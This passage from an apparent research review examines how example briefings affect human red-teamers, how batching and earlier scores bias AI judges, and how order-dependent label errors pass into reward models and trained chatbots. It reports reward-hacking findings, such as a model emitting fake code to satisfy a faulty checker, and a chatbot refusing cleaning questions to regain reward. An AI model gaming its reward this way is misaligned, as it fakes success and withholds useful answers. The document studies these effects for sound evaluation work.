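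Real briefings differ widely in their use of examples. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming works, 38 of which used human testers. Some briefings had no examples, while others contrasted good and bad ones in detail. Among the exercises that Feffer and colleagues could classify, people worked alone in 14 and in teams in 5, so the briefing may often be the main source of shared examples.

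Feffer and colleagues then had a language model rewrite five real briefings for different harms and carry out 22,500 attacks based on them. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the briefing contained examples and 14.4% when it didn't. However, only two of the five briefings had examples, and one of those was more than twice as long as any of the others. The published p-value (below 0.001) is based on thousands of attacks, but the comparison is between two briefings with examples and three without. The simulation also didn't measure the variety of attacks, so it can't show whether examples reduced it. Feffer and colleagues argue that an exercise can't certify the absence of harms that participants weren't instructed to look for.

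Automated attackers can also narrow their range of attacks, but because they are rewarded for success rather than because they remember a striking case. A person who earns a bounty for each successful attack has a similar incentive. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), AI attackers that trained against a defending model came to use a smaller range of attacks, and updating the defender only delayed this. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) explains that this narrowing harms safety training because repeated similar attacks give the defender a narrower range of failures to learn from.

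No published study appears to have randomly assigned human red-teamers to see different examples. The claim that examples narrow their search therefore rests on studies of designers, students and question writers, and on records of red-teaming in which nobody varied the examples. Feffer and colleagues say their simulations can't replace research with people. A direct test would give some testers no example, some a common one and the rest different ones, with equal time and pay. Graders who didn't know which group each tester was in would then count the successful attacks and the kinds of weakness they revealed.

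## AI models that grade several items in one prompt

AI judges are language models that grade or compare outputs in place of people. A human grader's memory can't be cleared between cases, but an AI judge carries nothing over from one prompt to the next. Grading a text doesn't change the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it responds. If one prompt contains the answer about poisonous gas and a fresh prompt contains only the guide to safe cleaning, the first text can't affect the second verdict.

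An AI judge has "recently seen cases" only if they are in its prompt. A company can save money by putting several there, because it then sends the instructions once, followed by, say, 25 comments, instead of paying for the same instructions with every comment. The model replies with a list of 25 verdicts. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece can depend on all the text before it. When it writes the twelfth verdict, that text includes all 25 comments, including those after the twelfth, and its own first eleven verdicts. A person working through a queue has usually seen only the earlier items.

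### The same comment in a different batch

In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) measured how often a verdict depends on the rest of the batch. They gave five open-weight models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, three tasks of 2,000 items. The models rated the harm in social media comments, marked students' short science answers and guessed the star ratings of customer reviews. Each model graded every item alone and also in batches of 25, with the items randomly divided into batches in three different ways.

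Moving a comment to a different random batch changed 13% to 16% of the harm verdicts, depending on the model. Trivial changes to the prompt, such as renaming the item labels or rewording the instruction, changed at most 4% to 7%. Changing the batch had about as large an effect on the science answers (11% to 22%) but a small effect on star ratings (3% to 4%), which are easier to judge. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6% to 15% of their verdicts on harm and science answers.

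The models often gave these unstable verdicts with high confidence. One model marked a student's answer correct with a probability of 0.97 when it graded the answer alone. It then marked the same answer partially correct in one batch and correct in another, both times with a probability of 1.00.

An ordinary accuracy check would hardly detect the effect of batching. Xie and Alanwar used AUROC, which for the harm task is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen harmful comment above a harmless one, counting ties as half. Batching changed the five models' AUROC by between −0.033 and +0.010 on harm and science answers. But Gemma-4, whose AUROC rose slightly, flagged 49% of comments as harmful when it graded them one at a time and 31% in batches. A company that switched to batches between two tests could report a large drop in harm that came entirely from the switch.

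### Order, place and company

Putting a comment in a new random batch changes its position in the list, the other comments in the batch, and their order. To separate these effects, Xie and Alanwar also reshuffled batches without changing their members, and replaced the other comments in a batch while keeping a comment in the same position. They then divided the difference between batches into its sources on a hidden score scale, where a verdict changes when the score crosses a threshold.

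The order of the neighbours accounted for 42% to 69% of the difference on harm and science answers, and the item's own place accounted for 9% to 32%. Which items shared the batch accounted for 11% to 22% in a later, more precise experiment. The rest came from combinations of place and membership. Most of the instability therefore came from how the batch was arranged rather than which items were in it. The neighbours were random, so few were likely to be close look-alikes, and the experiment doesn't show how strongly a look-alike would affect a verdict.

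Reordering the other items in a batch changed 4% of verdicts on the first item, compared with 10% to 12% of verdicts on items in the other positions tested. The model has written no verdicts when it grades the first item, which suggests that its earlier verdicts affect its later ones.

Xie and Alanwar tested this by stopping a model just before it wrote a verdict, editing the text up to that point, and checking which verdict had become most likely. They edited all the earlier verdicts at once, so the results don't give the effect of a single one:

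| Edit | Verdicts on the next item that changed |
|---|---|
| Earlier verdicts from another batch, same texts | 7% to 23% |
| Neighbours' texts from another batch, same verdicts | 9% to 26% |
| Both from the other batch | 9% to 22% |
| Every earlier verdict one level lower | 8% to 54% |
| Earlier verdicts as the model gives them to each item alone | 2% to 12% |

The texts and verdicts of earlier items both affect later verdicts, but their effects don't simply add up. Replacing both changed no more of the later verdicts than replacing only one, perhaps because a mismatch between texts and verdicts has its own effect. The counts include changes in either direction, so they don't show whether a low earlier verdict lowered or raised the next one.

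### Why small shifts change many verdicts

A batch can change many verdicts even if it shifts the scores only slightly. Suppose that items' scores follow a standard normal distribution and that the model labels everything above 0 harmful. Each batch adds its own random noise to an item's score, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the noise makes up about 1% of the total variance. An item's verdict changes between two batches when one of its scores is above 0 and the other is below.

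The difference between two independent noise values has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √2 = 0.141, and its average size is 0.141 × √(2/π) = 0.113. Near 0, the density of a standard normal distribution is 1/√(2π) = 0.399, which means that an interval of width 0.113 contains about 0.113 × 0.399 of all items:

share of changed verdicts ≈ 0.113 × 0.399 ≈ 0.045

So noise that makes up 1% of the variance changes about 4.5% of verdicts, and noise that makes up 10% changes 14.4%. The share of verdicts changed grows with the standard deviation of the noise, not with its variance.

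The loss in AUROC, by contrast, is roughly proportional to the noise variance. Under Xie and Alanwar's formulas, noise that makes up 10% of the variance within each class would lower an AUROC of 0.80 by only about 0.01, but it would change about 12% of verdicts if the threshold lies midway between the classes.

The same arithmetic explains why voting only partly solves the problem. Xie and Alanwar had the five models grade each batch in nine different orders and took the majority verdict on each item. The share of verdicts that changed between two sets of batches fell from an average of 14.6% to 8.1%. Depending on the model and task, 52% to 60% of the changes remained, even with nine times as many grading runs.

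Averaging nine independent noise values divides their standard deviation by three, so about a third of the changes would remain if the scores were averaged. A majority vote removes fewer changes, because it counts a score just above the threshold the same as one far above it. Xie and Alanwar calculate that 42% to 45% would remain after a nine-way vote if all the noise came from the arrangement. The actual share is higher because all nine orders contain the same 25 items, so the vote doesn't remove the effect of sharing a prompt with those items.

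Voting over different batches removes that effect too, but it doesn't reproduce the verdicts a model gives when it grades each item alone. The majority verdict across 15 random batches differed from the single-item verdict on 8% to 18% of items, compared with 11% to 20% for one batch. Batching therefore shifts some verdicts consistently, though not always for the worse. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, when the two verdicts disagreed, the batched majority matched the human label more often than the single-item verdict did.

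### Fewer acceptances after an acceptance

In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) had three commercial models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5) accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 batches, each with all 30 in a new random order. In all three models, the previous decision affected the next in a clear direction. Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance, a gap of 6.4 percentage points (95% interval 3.9 to 8.9).

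As with a fixed number of "true" labels in a batch of texts, part of this gap could arise without any influence between proposals. If Gemini always accepted the same proposals, the gap would be 1/29, or 3.4 points. The low end of the interval is above 3.4 points, so this effect can't explain the whole gap, but it may explain up to half of it.

Li and Ding's statistical model avoids the problem because it estimates a separate quality for every proposal:

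log-odds(accept) = quality + b × previous + c × first + leniency

"Previous" is 1 if the judge accepted the preceding proposal and 0 otherwise, "first" is 1 for the opening proposal, and "leniency" is a random amount shared by the whole batch. For Gemini, b is −0.53, so accepting one proposal multiplies the odds of accepting the next by 0.59. A borderline proposal with a 50% chance of acceptance after a rejection would have a 37% chance after an acceptance. The raw gap is smaller because many proposals aren't borderline and because acceptances cluster in lenient batches.

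The other two models were also influenced by verdicts further back. Claude's coefficients for the last three verdicts were −1.06, −0.38 and −0.31, and it was much more likely to accept the first proposal in a batch. The statistical model fitted to its verdicts predicts that, in a batch of six equally good proposals, Claude would accept the first 91% of the time and the second only 42%. Li and Ding tested the fitted models on 100 new batches, and the models' 95% prediction intervals covered 34 of the 36 observed frequencies of one verdict following another.

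The alternation resembles the gambler's fallacy in people, but contrast with a strong earlier proposal could also produce it. The formula includes the last verdict but not the quality of the last proposal, so it can't be used to tell the two explanations apart. In Chen, Liu and colleagues' work on search relevance, language models that graded documents in batches also showed mostly contrast.

Random order prevents this effect from favouring any one item on average. Li and Ding also tried a stricter arrangement, a Williams square, in which every item appears equally often in each position and directly after each other item. The orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB form such a square for four items. In simulations with six items, the square raised the chance of picking the best item by 1 to 3 percentage points for a judge like Claude, which treats positions unevenly. It made no measurable difference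 for a judge like Gemini.

Comparing two groups of items is harder. Suppose one group has two proposals with log-odds of acceptance of −2.5 and 1.5, while both proposals in the other have −0.5. The groups have the same average log-odds, but their average acceptance rates are 45% and 38%. In a simulation with 15 items per group and equal average quality, plain averaging ranked the more varied group higher 83% of the time with 30 batches and 98% with 150, so more data made the wrong answer look more certain. Fitting the statistical model avoided this bias.

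However, whether that answer is wrong depends on the question. If a company wants to know which chatbot gives harmful answers more often, the average rate is the right measure. Li and Ding's warning applies when someone interprets the rate as a measure of average quality.

### A score from an earlier round

A judge's prompt can also contain an earlier verdict on the same item, as happens when a company sends a rejected draft back for revision and keeps the old score in the record. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 20 fixed texts to score from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Some prompts contained only the text and the instructions. Others also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The earlier score was a random number below 4, so it contained no information about the text.

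Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when the prompt included this record. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score fell by 0.71 points, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the drops were 0.41 points and 14 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B's average barely changed. Since every earlier score was a failing one, the study can't show whether a high score would have raised the next one.

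Calling this anchoring may be too specific. Under the simple anchoring formula, the new score should rise with the earlier one. On one summary, GPT-4.1's score rose by 0.27 points for each extra point in the earlier score. But on one creative writing task, the score dropped from 5.00 to 4.36 when the record was present, and was nearly the same whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. In that case, the model may have treated the text as one that had already failed.

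A warning to ignore the record had mixed results. On the summary, GPT-4.1's score no longer depended on the size of the earlier score, but the total drop was 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the warning. Requiring step-by-step analysis increased the drop to 0.63 points. The warning worked better in a second experiment, in which GPT-4.1 sorted 441 items from a company's messaging campaigns into compliant, drifting and prohibited. On items that an older classifier had labelled correctly, a wrong earlier label cut accuracy from 76% to 68% when there was no warning. Adding the warning brought accuracy to 74%, whether or not the wrong label was there.

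Including the earlier label in the prompt also made GPT-4.1 less likely to correct mistakes. It corrected 22% of the older classifier's wrong labels when the prompt left them out and 11% when the prompt included them. A company that uses a second AI judge to check the first would therefore catch more errors by hiding the first judge's verdicts from the second.

### Several criteria for one answer

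Batches can also consist of questions instead of texts. Many AI judges work from a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared asking about all the criteria in one call with asking about each in a separate call, using medical and scientific answers. They treated the majority verdict of three stronger models as correct.

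Grading the criteria together in one prompt lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. The smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, became more permissive at every position in the rubric, and more so in the early and middle parts than near the end. The larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, changed much less.

Zhang and colleagues also used the verdicts to train chatbots. Batched verdicts produced the better chatbot in only six of 16 comparisons, and by at most 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest loss from batching was 0.039. Most differences were small in both directions, so the harm to training is less certain than the loss of accuracy.

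### A scored example added on purpose

If an earlier case can shift a judge's standard, a well-chosen example might keep it steady. Lail and Markham (2026) tested this in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, using RewardBench 2, a benchmark where the judge scores four answers to the same question in separate calls. The judge succeeds only if it gives the correct answer the highest score, with no tie. Lail and Markham added to each prompt one example answer and the score the same model had given it.

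GPT-5.4 picked the right answer 71.7% of the time without an example, 72.4% with a good answer as the example, and 73.8% with a bad one. An example from a different category helped as much as a good one from the same category, so the benefit probably came from showing how to use the scale. The benefit disappeared when Lail and Markham averaged eight scores per answer (81.5% without an example, 81.7% with a bad one). Adding a single sentence about what to look for raised accuracy more, to 74.7% with one score per answer and 83.6% with eight.

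The main danger of an example is that it shifts the scores. In this design, all four answers to a question came with the same example, so a shift that affected them equally could not change the winner. If the scores are 8, 6, 5 and 4 and the example lowers each by one point, the first answer still wins, but it would fail if it needed an 8 to pass. This may be why an earlier score did little harm on RewardBench 2 but lowered pass rates sharply in Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment, although the two tests also used different kinds of earlier score.

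An example is therefore most likely to calibrate a judge when its score is correct and every item in the comparison comes with the same example. Even then, it may make the judge stricter or more lenient overall, and someone has to check the judge's verdicts against known labels to find out. An example is more likely to bias the judge when different items come with different examples, when its score is wrong, or when it resembles an item that deserves a different label. For instance, an answer about poisonous gas, marked harmful, would be a poor sole example for a judge grading guides to safe cleaning. Adding a harmless text about the same products would at least show which difference matters, though none of these studies tested such matched pairs.

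### Which tests used harm labels

Xie and Alanwar used comments from a hate speech dataset with human ratings, so their main result applies directly to harm grading. Kapetanovic and colleagues included a class of prohibited content in their messages but didn't report its results separately. RewardBench 2 has a safety category that tests whether the judge prefers answers that refuse harmful requests. GPT-5.4 scored 87.3% in that category without an example and 87.7% to 89.9% with one, but the differences were within the margin of error. Li and Ding's proposals and Zhang and colleagues' rubrics had no safety labels.

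None of these studies tested for the cleaning-guide mistake, in which a harmless text follows a harmful look-alike. The closest evidence comes from an earlier study by Xie and Alanwar of a commercial moderation model, which graded Chinese comments in batches of 16. Grouping the comments by topic instead of in file order changed 6.7% of verdicts on one dataset and 8.7% on another, while running the same batches twice changed fewer than 2%. Grouping by topic puts similar comments side by side, but it also changes their order and which comments share a batch, so the similarity may not have caused the changes. A direct test would be easy to run. A researcher could give a model the same guide after a harmful look-alike, after an unrelated harmful text, and alone, with no memory carried over between trials.

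### One item per prompt

The surest remedy is to put each item in its own prompt. Smaller batches help less than one might expect. Even with five items per prompt instead of 25, 9% to 16% of verdicts on harm and science answers differed from the verdicts on the same items graded alone.

Separate prompts repeat the instructions every time, but caching makes the repetition cheaper. The provider stores its processing of the shared opening of the prompt and charges a fraction of the normal price to reuse it. If the instructions have S tokens (the word pieces that providers bill for), each item has L tokens, a cached token costs a fraction c of the full price and a batch holds k items, the input costs per item are:

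one item per prompt, cached: c × S + L

batch without a cache: S/k + L

For instructions of 2,000 tokens, items of 100 tokens, a cached price of 10% and batches of 25, the costs compare as follows:

| Method | Cost per item, in full-price input tokens |
|---|---|
| One item per prompt, no cache | 2,100 |
| One item per prompt, cached | 300 |
| Batch of 25, no cache | 180 |
| Batch of 25, cached | 108 |

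Caching removes most of the extra cost of grading items one at a time. A single item with caching still costs 1.7 times as much as an item in an uncached batch of 25 and 2.8 times as much as one in a cached batch of 25. It would be cheaper than an item in an uncached batch of five, which comes to 500 tokens. The formulas leave out the cost of the model's answers and of first storing the instructions.

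The saving also depends on the layout and length of the prompt. All the shared text, including the request for a verdict, has to come before the item. Anthropic and OpenAI cache the opening of a prompt only if it has at least 512 to 4,096 tokens, depending on the model, so short instructions may not qualify. With 300 tokens of instructions and no cache, an item graded alone would use 400 tokens, compared with 112 per item in a batch of 25. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can cache instructions of any length at almost no cost.

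Grading items separately removes the influence of other items but not every source of inconsistency. Rewording the instruction still changed 3% to 5% of the five models' single-item harm verdicts. Separate grading also doesn't remove the influence of an old score for the same item, so the company has to remove any such score from the prompt.

For companies that keep using batches, Xie and Alanwar recommend counting how many verdicts differ between two random batches, and how many differ between batched and single-item grading, then comparing these counts with the effect of renaming the item labels. The check needs no human labels, and a company can run it on a sample of its own data before deciding whether separate prompts are worth the price.

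## From biased labels to a trained model

A wrong verdict from a rater or an AI judge does lasting harm if it changes the model trained on it. Many don't, because errors in opposite directions mostly cancel out over thousands of labels. The errors that do change the model tend to correlate with a feature of the text, such as its topic or the style of the answer.

### An order term in the preference formula

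In the Bradley-Terry formula, the log-odds that a rater chooses answer A equal the difference between the two scores, rA − rB. An effect of earlier cases adds one term:

log-odds(A) = rA − rB + d

Here d depends on what the rater saw before the pair. It is positive if the earlier cases made A more attractive and negative if they made B more attractive. The reward model still fits every choice using only rA and rB.

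Suppose A is truly better by 1, so an unaffected rater would choose it 73.1% of the time. If d is +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, raters choose A in 81.8% of judgments in one half and 62.2% in the other. A reward model that fits the average, 72.0%, learns a difference of 0.94, so it still ranks the answers correctly and only slightly understates the gap.

Now suppose A contains a safety warning and B doesn't, and raters always judge such pairs just after an answer about poisonous gas, which makes warnings seem more valuable. If d is +0.5 every time, they choose A 81.8% of the time and the reward model learns a difference of 1.5, with the extra 0.5 counted as real quality. The model would also score A higher by 0.5 if the two answers were equally good, and would still rank A first if B were better by 0.3.

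Real projects probably fall between these two cases. In this table, the earlier case adds 0.5 in favour of A in some judgments and 0.5 in favour of B in the rest:

| Judgments in which the earlier case favours A | Rate of choosing A | Difference the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72.0% | 0.94 |
| 75% | 76.9% | 1.20 |
| 90% | 79.8% | 1.37 |
| 100% | 81.8% | 1.50 |

Training can enlarge the error. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) shows that under ideal training, a shift in reward multiplies the odds of producing A rather than B by exp(shift/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its starting version. With a shift of 0.5 and λ = 0.25, the odds rise 7.4-fold, so a chatbot that would have produced the response with a warning half the time produces it 88% of the time.

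### Which errors a model can learn

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) studies a formula of the same form, in which each annotator has a bias that adds to the log-odds when only one of the two answers has a certain attribute, such as greater length. The paper proves that the differences between annotators' biases can be determined from the votes, but the average bias cannot. If every annotator favours long answers equally, the votes look exactly as they would if long answers were better.

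They also prove that a chatbot can reproduce only the annotators' average, not the differences between them, because it never learns who cast a vote. The same reasoning applies to d. A reward model can't represent what a rater read five minutes earlier, but it can represent the average of d for a given kind of answer. If that average is zero for every kind, the order effect adds noise and slightly shrinks the learned differences in reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) similarly shows that the sign of the raters' average bias determines whether the learned reward favours agreeing with the user.

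### How order and content become linked

Shuffling the items separately for each rater keeps d unrelated to content, but several common practices don't.

Sorting batches by topic lets a rater read up on household chemistry once and then judge fifty pairs about it. But it also means that texts about cleaning products usually follow other texts about cleaning products, including some dangerous ones, while poems follow poems. If seeing dangerous texts makes raters more cautious, this will affect their ratings of texts about cleaning products much more than their ratings of poems. A reward model can recognise the topic, so it can learn this bias.

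In active learning, a program chooses which items people label next, usually those for which the current model's predictions are least certain. If those items are about cleaning products, raters see a run of similar borderline texts, and earlier cases should have the most influence on judgments of texts like these. The raters' labels then affect what the program selects next, so an early mistake can also change which items they see later.

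Companies often collect labels in rounds as a model improves. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends repeated data collection because training changes a model's answers, and separately lists annotator drift as a source of error. Both can happen at once, with raters' standards rising as the answers improve. Suppose raters accept 50% of answers in the first round, and the next round's answers are better by 1 in log-odds. Raters with an unchanged standard would accept 73% of them, but raters whose standard has risen by 0.5 would accept only 62%. A model trained on both rounds learns only half of the improvement, and may account for the other half by penalizing whatever distinguishes the newer answers, such as their length. Comparisons between two answers from the same round largely avoid this problem, because the rater's standard affects both answers equally.

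When all raters see items in the same order, every label for a given item has the same error. A reward model trained on many items can average these errors out if the order is random, but not if the order follows topic or date.

Nobody has published logs that show how common such links are in AI rating. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that the available datasets often lack records of how companies route tasks to workers. They also note that a few vendors and platforms often organise the work, so many raters may share the same schedule and recent material.

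### Why more raters may not help

Companies usually deal with unreliable labels by asking more people. That works if the raters make independent mistakes. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of c, the variance of the average of n raters is:

variance of the mean = (variance of one rater / n) × (1 + (n − 1)c)

With five raters and c = 0.2, the last factor is 1.8, so the five provide as much information as 5/1.8, or about 2.8, independent raters. However many raters the company adds, together they can never provide more information than 1/c = 5 independent raters.

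Raters' errors can be correlated because the raters all saw the same item just before. Suppose each rater's error has a variance of 5, of which 1 comes from that shared item and 4 from independent personal lapses. The average error of five raters then has a variance of 1 + 4/5 = 1.8. With a hundred raters the variance is 1.04, and adding more can't bring it below 1. This fits the translation scores, where a gap of 0.12 standard deviations remained after averaging 15 workers.

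The formula describes scatter around an average, not an error in the average. If earlier cases push every rater towards A by 0.5, the average of a million raters will still be off by 0.5, even if their other errors are independent.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured these correlations in AI judges. The errors of five small open-weight models had a correlation of 0.20, and they calculated that the five models were equivalent to 2.77 independent judges, almost exactly as in the example above. Three leading models from different companies were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

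Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models labelling textual entailment were worth only about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. A panel's agreement can therefore be weak evidence when its members share a source of error. Earlier cases didn't cause the correlations in this study, but seeing cases in the same fixed order could be a shared source of error for human raters.

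### Random errors in training data

Several experiments support the claim that random errors do limited damage. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), random noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 preference labels, but reward learning followed the same overall trend as without noise, though slightly less closely.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, moved every label in a preference dataset one level up or down, for example from "better" to "slightly better". The reward model's average accuracy on a standard benchmark was 0.846, compared with 0.843 for the original labels. A coin flip decided the direction for each label, so the shift resembles the case in which d is random, although the paper calls it "systematic". The error is also mild, because moving one level can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it. When they replaced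 half of the labels with random ones, accuracy fell to 0.757.

Random errors sometimes harm training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of training with automatic rewards, where a program or model checks each answer. In one study, a model scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with wrong rewards on 40% of questions, compared with 76% after training without errors. But another model collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were wrong.

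Errors in preference data may not be random. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that they depend on the item, because complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. Order effects should also be concentrated in such items. This concentration alone doesn't favour one kind of answer, but it makes labels less reliable for the items on which a model most needs guidance.

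### Systematic errors in training data

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors directly. They trained two language models on sums with decimal numbers and built errors into the program that checked the answers. Random errors mostly delayed learning. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write text that looked like code, followed by an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%, since a model can start with that word and still do the sum.

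The overall error rate didn't predict the damage to the model. In another test, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. When it accepted only those that were too high, or only those that were too low, it made fewer errors at the start, but the results were worse because the errors all pushed the model in one direction.

Wrongly rejecting good answers did less harm to accuracy. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. Graders make the same kind of error when they mark a guide to safe cleaning as harmful. A chatbot could then recover its reward by refusing to discuss cleaning products, and its training scores would look good even though users had lost a useful answer.

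These experiments used an automatic checker whose rule never changed. Ferrara and colleagues used data closer to human preference data. They took pairs of chatbot answers and signed each answer with a first name typical of women or men, and of Black or white people. Sixty simulated annotators then voted, with an average bias of about 1.0 in log-odds towards women's names and towards names typical of Black people. The researchers trained chatbots on these votes with direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't use a separate reward model. Before training, the chatbots used each kind of name about half the time. Afterwards, they signed with a woman's name about 96% of the time.

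The amplification was even stronger for names typical of Black people. Twenty of the sixty annotators leaned the other way, and among answers that differed only in the name, the one with such a name won about 67% of the votes. Yet after training, the smaller chatbot used such names 99% of the time. Adding a bias term to the training formula removed 81% to 95% of these shifts, but only because the researchers had specified which attribute to correct. With an order effect, researchers may not know which attribute the earlier cases led annotators to favour.

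A bias in real votes doesn't always affect the trained model so strongly. In a dataset from 227 human annotators, Ferrara and colleagues found that people favoured longer answers and formatting such as lists about equally. Training on their votes made the smaller chatbot's answers a third longer but hardly changed how often it used formatting. Longer answers may be better, so not all of the added length is an error.

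Existing reward models show a similar gap between labels and learned preferences. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked at 2,500 examples from the training data of four reward models. When only one of two answers used technical jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. In new pairs that differed mainly in jargon, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Adding training examples that marked the answer with more jargon as worse reduced the disagreement by 17 percentage points. This shows that the models' preference responds to the data, though it doesn't prove that the slight imbalance in the original labels caused the preference.

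### Errors in a safety classifier

A safety classifier is a model trained to label text as harmful or harmless. The effect of random errors on choosing between classifiers is easy to calculate. If a share e of the labels are wrong at random, then:

measured error = e + (1 − 2e) × true error

With e = 0.2, two classifiers with true error rates of 10% and 15% have apparent error rates of 26% and 29%. The gap shrinks, but the better classifier still has the lower apparent rate. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) explains that this is why a learner can still find a good classifier by minimising errors on noisy labels.

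Labeling errors that depend on content can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Suppose 10% of a test set is harmless cases that look harmful. One classifier labels them all correctly and another flags them all as harmful, while both make mistakes on 5% of everything else. Their true error rates are 4.5% and 14.5%. If graders have marked 60% of the look-alikes harmful, the measured rates are 10.5% and 8.5%, so the worse classifier appears better. More test data with the same labeling errors would make this wrong result look more certain.

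*Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) found that image classifiers stayed accurate when a small share of their labels were systematically wrong, but their accuracy collapsed when the share was large. No published experiment appears to have deliberately added look-alike errors to the training labels of a safety classifier.

### From the labelling form to the model

The study by Kern and colleagues is the best early evidence that the way people label harm can change a trained model. They trained BERT, an early language model, on the labels from each of the five form layouts described earlier, with separate classifiers for hate speech and offensive language. Each training set had 6,750 labels for the same 2,250 tweets, and they repeated the training ten times.

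For offensive language, the classifier for the single-screen layout was the least accurate. On test labels from all five layouts, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on offensive and other tweets) was 77.2%, while the other four classifiers scored 79.2% to 80.2%. Its predictions also agreed less with those of the other four (0.68 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement) than those four agreed with each other (0.86 to 0.90).

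The two-pass layouts, which ask each question in a separate pass, are more relevant to the effect of earlier cases. People used the "offensive" label less often in the second pass, but classifiers trained on first-pass and second-pass labels were almost equally accurate, at 79.4% and 79.7%. Timing mattered more for the test labels. Classifiers for offensive language scored worse against second-pass labels than against first-pass labels, which Kern and colleagues suggest may be due to tired annotators. A company could therefore underrate a classifier because of when people labelled the test set.

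Each layout had its own group of about 180 annotators, so some of the differences between classifiers may come from the people rather than the layout. Repeating the training ten times measures chance variation in training, but not how much the results would vary with a new group using the same layout. The study also varied the layout but not which tweets people saw first.

### The rater-distress hypothesis

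Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that earlier cases could affect a chatbot through the rater's mood. Raters who work under strain for long periods, for example while reading about abuse or self-harm, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional approval. A chatbot trained on their choices might comfort distressed users at length and be slow to suggest practical help.

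Their example shows how a small change could enter the reward. If 20% of labels come from raters in this state, and the state raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by 15 percentage points, the overall chance rises from 50% to 53%. The reward model then adds 0.12 to the reward for such answers. These numbers are illustrative, and there are no data yet on whether the effect exists or how large it is. The evidence on working conditions comes mostly from content moderation, not from people who compare chatbot answers.

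The paper proposes an audit and predicts that the comforting style will appear mainly in answers to prompts about grief, abuse or loneliness, rather than to neutral questions. A pilot would give 200 prompts to versions of one public model from three successive stages of training. It would test whether the style can be measured reliably, but could not show what caused it, since companies may train for warmth on purpose. To test the cause, researchers would need records of what each rater read and chose over time, or an experiment that controls the raters' conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say their hypothesis would be weaker if raters' choices stayed stable over time after accounting for topic, model version and changes in the guidelines.

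### Measured and derived links

Researchers have tested several links between an earlier case and a trained model, but in separate studies and mostly with other sources of bias:

| Link | Status |
|---|---|
| Earlier items change later labels | Measured in medicine, text labelling and AI judges; no general contrast effect found among Chatbot Arena voters |
| Order goes together with content in AI rating projects | Derived from common ways of arranging the work; no published measurements |
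| The method of labelling changes the trained model | Measured by Kern and colleagues for the layout of a form |
| A bias towards one kind of answer enters the chatbot | Measured by Ferrara and colleagues with simulated annotators |
| An earlier case changes a trained model | Derived from the links above; no direct experiment |

The size of the effect depends heavily on how closely the order of answers follows their content, which has not been measured. In the textual entailment task, a previous "true" label shifted the log-odds of the next by about 0.17. Suppose harm labels shifted by as much, and one kind of answer always followed a "harmful" label while another always followed a "harmless" one. The whole 0.17 would then enter the reward, and with λ = 0.25 it would roughly double or halve the odds of the chatbot producing one kind rather than the other. If the two kinds followed a "harmful"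 label 60% and 40% of the time, only a fifth of the shift would enter the reward, and the odds would change by about 15%. A company that records the order of its labels could calculate those percentages.

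## Rating procedures that reduce the effect

A company can reduce the effect of earlier cases by changing the order of the items, changing what it asks raters to do, or adjusting the labels afterwards. Few of these procedures have been tested directly on people who rate AI systems ("AI raters" in the table), so most of the evidence again comes from other work.

| Procedure | What it acts on | How far tested |
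|---|---|---|
| A separate random order for each rater | Errors that raters share | Only proposed |
| Spacing look-alike cases apart | Memory of a similar example | Only proposed, though one AI dataset does it |
| A steady share of harmful items | Moving reference; expectations about how common harm is | Other work |
| Comparing two items instead of scoring one | Moving reference | AI raters, from voting records without an experiment |
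| Reference items and hidden repeats | Reveals threshold drift | Other work |
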